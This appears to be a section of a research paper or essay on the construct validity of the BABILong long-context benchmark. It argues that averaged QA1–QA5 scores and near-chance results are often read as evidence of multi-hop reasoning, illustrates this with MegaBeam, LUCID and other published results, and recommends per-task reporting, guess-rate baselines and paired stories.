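Most papers that use BABILong run it as released, without balanced or paired stories. Judging their results requires considering construct validity, which is whether a score measures the ability its name suggests. Validity depends on what people use the score for as well as on the test. For example, a maths exam written in difficult English partly measures reading, so its marks may still predict who will cope with a course taught in English, even if they are a poor guide to who understands algebra.

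A BABILong score can be good evidence that a model finds facts in long text but poor evidence that it connects them. Papers from 2025 and 2026 often use the same score to support both claims.

### What the average hides

The number that papers usually quote is the average of QA1 to QA5, and only QA2 and QA3 have more than one relevant fact. Suppose a model answers every question in QA1, QA4 and QA5 correctly and guesses among six places on the other two tasks. Its average is:

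(100 + 16.7 + 16.7 + 100 + 100) / 5 = 66.7%

So a model can get two thirds of the marks without connecting two facts. If it used one-fact rules instead of guessing, and those rules did as well as in the idealised model (37.5% on QA2 and about 22% on QA3), its average would be about 72%. A model could even average 85%, the level Kuratov and colleagues call satisfactory, with 100% on QA2 and only 25% on QA3.

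*Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (Wu and Song, 2025) gives enough detail to show this in practice. Wu and Song trained MegaBeam, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts about 512,000 tokens, and tested it with BABILong's official code. They report a score of 35% at 512K, which they call competitive. The table compares MegaBeam's score on each task with the question-only score of Kaushik and Lipton's bAbI-trained network.

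| Task | Relevant facts | MegaBeam at 512K | Network with only the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA1 | 1 | 29% | 18% |
| QA2 | 2 | 3% | 17% |
| QA3 | 3 | 18% | 22% |
| QA4 | 1 | 44% | 22% |
| QA5 | 1 | 75% | 34% |
| Average | | 33.8% | 22.6% |

MegaBeam's five scores average 33.8%, slightly below the reported 35%. The three single-fact tasks contribute 88% of that average, and QA5 alone contributes 44%. Wu and Song discuss each task separately and acknowledge that MegaBeam struggles with multi-fact reasoning in long texts. But a reader who saw only the 35% could easily think the model was reasoning over scattered facts about a third of the time.

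### Task numbers are not a scale of depth

*Dropping the Anchor* (Sood, Acharya and Nayak, 2026) presents Pulsar Attention, a method for dividing a long text among several processors that was meant to improve on the earlier Star Attention. The paper reports results on QA1, QA3 and QA5 as "representative of increasing reasoning depth", and calls both QA3 and QA5 multi-hop. At 16K, with the chosen settings, both methods scored highest on QA5, supposedly the deepest task. Pulsar scored 37% on QA1, 44% on QA3 and 63% on QA5, while Star Attention scored 35%, 33% and 58%.

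High accuracy doesn't prove that a task is shallow, since a question with many steps could still have few possible answers. BABILong's own list is better evidence that QA5 is shallow, because it gives the task one relevant fact. *Dropping the Anchor* doesn't mention a second fact either, and describes the questions as asking who gave an object, or what one person gave another.

In an example of QA5 from Weston and colleagues, a single sentence answers each question, although some researchers describe the task as transitive reasoning about a chain of possession. Mary gives the cake to Fred, Fred gives the cake to Bill, and Bill gives Jeff the milk. That description is tempting because the cake passes along a chain, but the questions are "Who gave the cake to Fred?" and "Who did Fred give the cake to?" If we delete Fred's gift to Bill, the answer to the first question is still Mary. A transitive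 question would be "Who gave the cake to the person who gave it to Bill?", which requires both sentences about the cake.

*More Than a Quick Glance* (Sood, Sharma and Agrawal, 2026), a paper on compressing the data a model stores about a text, labels QA5 "Complex Relations" and says it can involve the relative positions of three things. That description sounds more like the compass questions in QA4. In the paper's tests at 16K, Llama 3.1 8B without compression scored 90% on QA5, compared with 58% on QA1, 19% on QA2 and 33% on QA3.

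QA5 is probably easier than QA1 in long texts because its questions share more words with the sentences that answer them. "Who gave the cake to Fred?" shares "gave", "cake" and "Fred" with the relevant sentence. "Where is Daniel?" shares only "Daniel", which appears in every sentence about him, including outdated ones.

Pulsar's 5-point gain on QA5 shows only that it got better at questions that need one fact, although Sood, Acharya and Nayak cite the gains on both QA3 and QA5 as support for their way of selecting multi-hop evidence. The 11-point gain on QA3 is more relevant, especially as QA1 improved by only 2 points. With 1,000 questions per task, the QA3 gain is too large to be sampling error. But it depended on how much text Pulsar kept in its summaries, and was 3 points and 1 point with the two other summary sizes they tried.

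### Scores close to guessing

At 512K, MegaBeam scored 3% on two-fact questions (QA2) and 18% on three-fact questions (QA3). Neither score is evidence of reasoning, and the gap doesn't show that three-fact questions are easier. A model that guessed among six places would get 17% on QA3, or 20% if it ruled out the place named in the question. If Wu and Song used the standard 100 questions per task, the standard error is about 4 points, so 18% is indistinguishable from guessing.

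MegaBeam's 3% on QA2 is too low to come from guessing randomly among the places, which would score about 17%. It may have answered that the text didn't mention the object, named something from the book, or given a place the object had already left. A QA2 question names only an object, whereas a QA3 question also names a place, which may prompt a model to answer with another place. If so, the 15-point gap between the tasks reflects the form of the questions. In *More Than a Quick Glance*, Llama 3.1 8B also scores lower on QA2 (6%) than on QA3 (21%) at 64K.

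Guessing also distorts comparisons between context lengths. Wu and Song calculate that MegaBeam retained 51% of its QA3 accuracy, which fell from about 35% to 18%. But a model that uses nothing from the story can still score 17% by guessing. MegaBeam's margin over guessing fell from about 18 points to about 1, so it retained roughly 7% of that margin.

On QA4, MegaBeam scored 47% at 32K, 52% at 64K and 44% at 512K, which Wu and Song describe as strong stability in relational reasoning. But if most QA4 items resemble the printed one, a model can score about 50% while ignoring the compass directions. We would then expect scores like MegaBeam's from a model that usually finds the story sentences but can't tell north from south. Finding those sentences in a text of half a million tokens would still be an achievement, but it wouldn't be evidence of relational reasoning.

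*LUCID* (Duvvuri, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Duvvuri and colleagues changed the attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, to reduce interference from irrelevant text. They fine-tuned models with about a billion parameters on BABILong's training set and tested them at 32K, 64K and 128K. The best version, LUCID-PaTH, averaged 21% to 25% on QA1 to QA5 at all three lengths. They call this "remarkable stability". Because the scores varied little between tasks, they also conclude that the model is robust on both single-hop and multi-hop questions.

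Kaushik and Lipton's network averaged 22.6% on the same five tasks without any useful story. That is a fair comparison for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning also teaches a model which answers are common. A model that ignored the text would score about the same at every length and fairly similarly across most tasks, so LUCID-PaTH's stability and low variation are no reason to think it was finding the facts. Kuratov and colleagues would class any score below 30% as a complete failure.

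LUCID-PaTH did outperform the alternatives. Standard attention averaged about 14% at 32K and almost zero at 128K, which is worse than guessing. So LUCID-PaTH probably kept producing sensible answers at lengths where the standard model no longer did. That is useful, but it doesn't confirm Duvvuri and colleagues' suggestion that the model could still retrieve facts scattered through the text.

The guess rate also varies between tasks. QA6 asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores about 50%. At 64K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% on QA6 and 24% on QA1. The QA1 score is further above its guess rate, but with only 100 questions it is weak evidence that the model found the right sentence.

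All these comparisons assume that a model can't earn credit by listing several places, which would raise the guess rate.

### When a model can search the text

Current models do much better on BABILong when they don't have to read everything at once. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 550 questions from ten BABILong tasks, at five lengths from 64K to 1 million tokens. The models either received the text directly or had it in a file that they could search for words and read in short passages, with no more than 16,000 tokens in view at any time.

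| Model | Text given directly | Text searched in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 94.0% |

The questions were the same in both conditions, so most of the errors in the first condition came from handling the long text rather than an inability to reason about the story. Some texts were also too long for Claude Opus 4.5, which accepts 200,000 tokens and could not have read a text of a million tokens in full.

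When the models received the text directly, they processed about 130,000 tokens per question on average. The average would have been nearly 400,000 if the questions had been spread evenly over lengths from 64K to 1 million, so either most of the questions came from the shorter lengths or the longer texts were cut. If texts were cut, some of the gain from searching came from giving the models facts that were missing from the cut versions.

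Belcak and colleagues report one score for all ten tasks together, but we can work out a minimum for QA2 and QA3, the tasks that involve chaining. If each task had the same number of questions, these two made up a fifth of the total. Even with perfect scores on the other eight tasks, a model would have to answer 60% of the QA2 and QA3 questions correctly to reach 92% overall, and 70% to reach 94%. In the idealised model, one-fact rules average about 30% on these two tasks, so both models were probably doing more than following such rules.

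By the same calculation, a model could score 67.1% or 70.7% while getting zero on both QA2 and QA3.

The search commands could provide more direct evidence of chaining. If a model searches for "milk", finds that Mary picked it up, and then searches for "Mary", it has used one fact to decide what to look for next. If it searches for "went to" and reads the last result, it may be using the last-place rule. Belcak and colleagues print commands of this kind for three other benchmarks. Counting both patterns on QA2 would show how often the model followed the intended route, though it could also collect every story sentence in one search and do the rest internally.

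### Measuring whether a model used the evidence

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, addresses the general problem that a correct answer doesn't show where it came from. Xia tests a model on the same questions under four conditions: with no evidence, with the full text, with passages chosen by a search system, and with only the passages labelled as evidence. The share of the possible benefit that a model gets from the full text is then:

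(full-text score − no-evidence score) / (labelled-evidence score − no-evidence score)

Suppose two models both score 60% with the full text, but one scores 10% with no evidence and the other 50%. The text helped the first model much more, but a table of ordinary accuracy scores wouldn't show this. The 7% calculated above for MegaBeam on QA3 is a rough version of this measure. It uses accuracy from guessing in place of the no-evidence score, and accuracy on shorter texts in place of the labelled-evidence score.

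In one experiment with generated questions, Qwen2.5-14B got 99.9% of the possible benefit when the text had 4,000 tokens and 16.3% when it had 32,000. When a search system supplied a few passages instead, the model got the full benefit at every length. The model could evidently answer the questions, but it had trouble finding or using the relevant passages in the longer texts.

Xia couldn't run the labelled-evidence condition on BABILong because the software that prepared the questions provided no evidence labels compatible with the measure. Xia ran the other three conditions on 200 questions from QA1, QA2, QA3, QA6 and QA7, at lengths from 0K to 4K, and used the answers only as an outside check on the main findings. The check didn't change those findings, but without the labelled-evidence condition it can't show how much of the available evidence the models used.

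BABILong's information about which facts are relevant could probably fill this gap, but even the complete method would not measure how many hops a question requires. The method gives the model either all the labelled evidence or none of it, so a model that needed only one of two supporting facts would get the same result as a model that needed both. Researchers would have to add a condition that replaces only one supporting fact to tell them apart. Xia also cautions that the measure describes how scores change with the evidence supplied, and doesn't identify the computation inside the model.

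### Uses that hold up

BABILong is a reasonable test of whether a model can find a short fact in a long text. QA1 is best for this because general-purpose models answer nearly all its questions at 0K, so errors at longer lengths come mainly from the added text. QA5 also works, though its questions contain more words that a search could match. The story sentences look different from the book around them, so a good score may not carry over to documents where the relevant sentence resembles the text around it.

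Comparing scores at different lengths within one task is also sound, because the type of question and the guess rate stay the same. MegaBeam's accuracy on QA1 fell from 73% at 64K to 51% at 128K, 37% at 256K and 29% at 512K. With 100 questions at each length, the first drop is too large to be chance, but the last one could be, and so could the rise in its QA5 score from 66% at 64K to 75% at 512K. These comparisons are most reliable when the same stories appear at every length.

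Comparing tasks to count reasoning steps is much less sound. QA1 and QA2 differ in more than the number of facts, so a 30-point gap between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of adding one hop. An average over all five tasks is even worse, because it mixes those differences with two more single-fact tasks.

### What a paper should report

A paper that uses BABILong should give the score for each task at each length, including 0K, along with the number of questions. If it needs averages, it can give one for QA1, QA4 and QA5 and another for QA2 and QA3. For MegaBeam at 512K, these would be 49% and 10.5%, which are much more informative than the single figure of 35%.

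Each score should appear next to a guess rate, which researchers can measure by giving the same model the question and the book text without the story. If they fine-tuned the model, they should also fine-tune a copy without the stories, so that it can learn which answers are common. It would also help to report how often the model names none of the possible answers. For MegaBeam's QA2 results, this would show whether the model named the wrong places or none.

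For QA2 and QA3, a paper should also report how well one-fact rules score on the same questions. The rules should include at least answering with the last place mentioned in the story for QA2, and with the place mentioned just before the one in the question for QA3. Researchers should choose the rules in advance and allow for sampling error, because on 100 questions a model that scores 45% may be no better than a rule that scores 38%.

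To support any claim that a model reasons in several steps, researchers need paired stories, one pair for each supporting fact. In BABILong, they should also keep the book text and the position of every sentence the same within a pair.

We would learn little from this test about a model that scores 18% on QA3, because the model would fail most pairs whatever method it used. The test would be far more informative for models like the two that Belcak and colleagues tested, which answer more than 90% of questions correctly when they can search the text.
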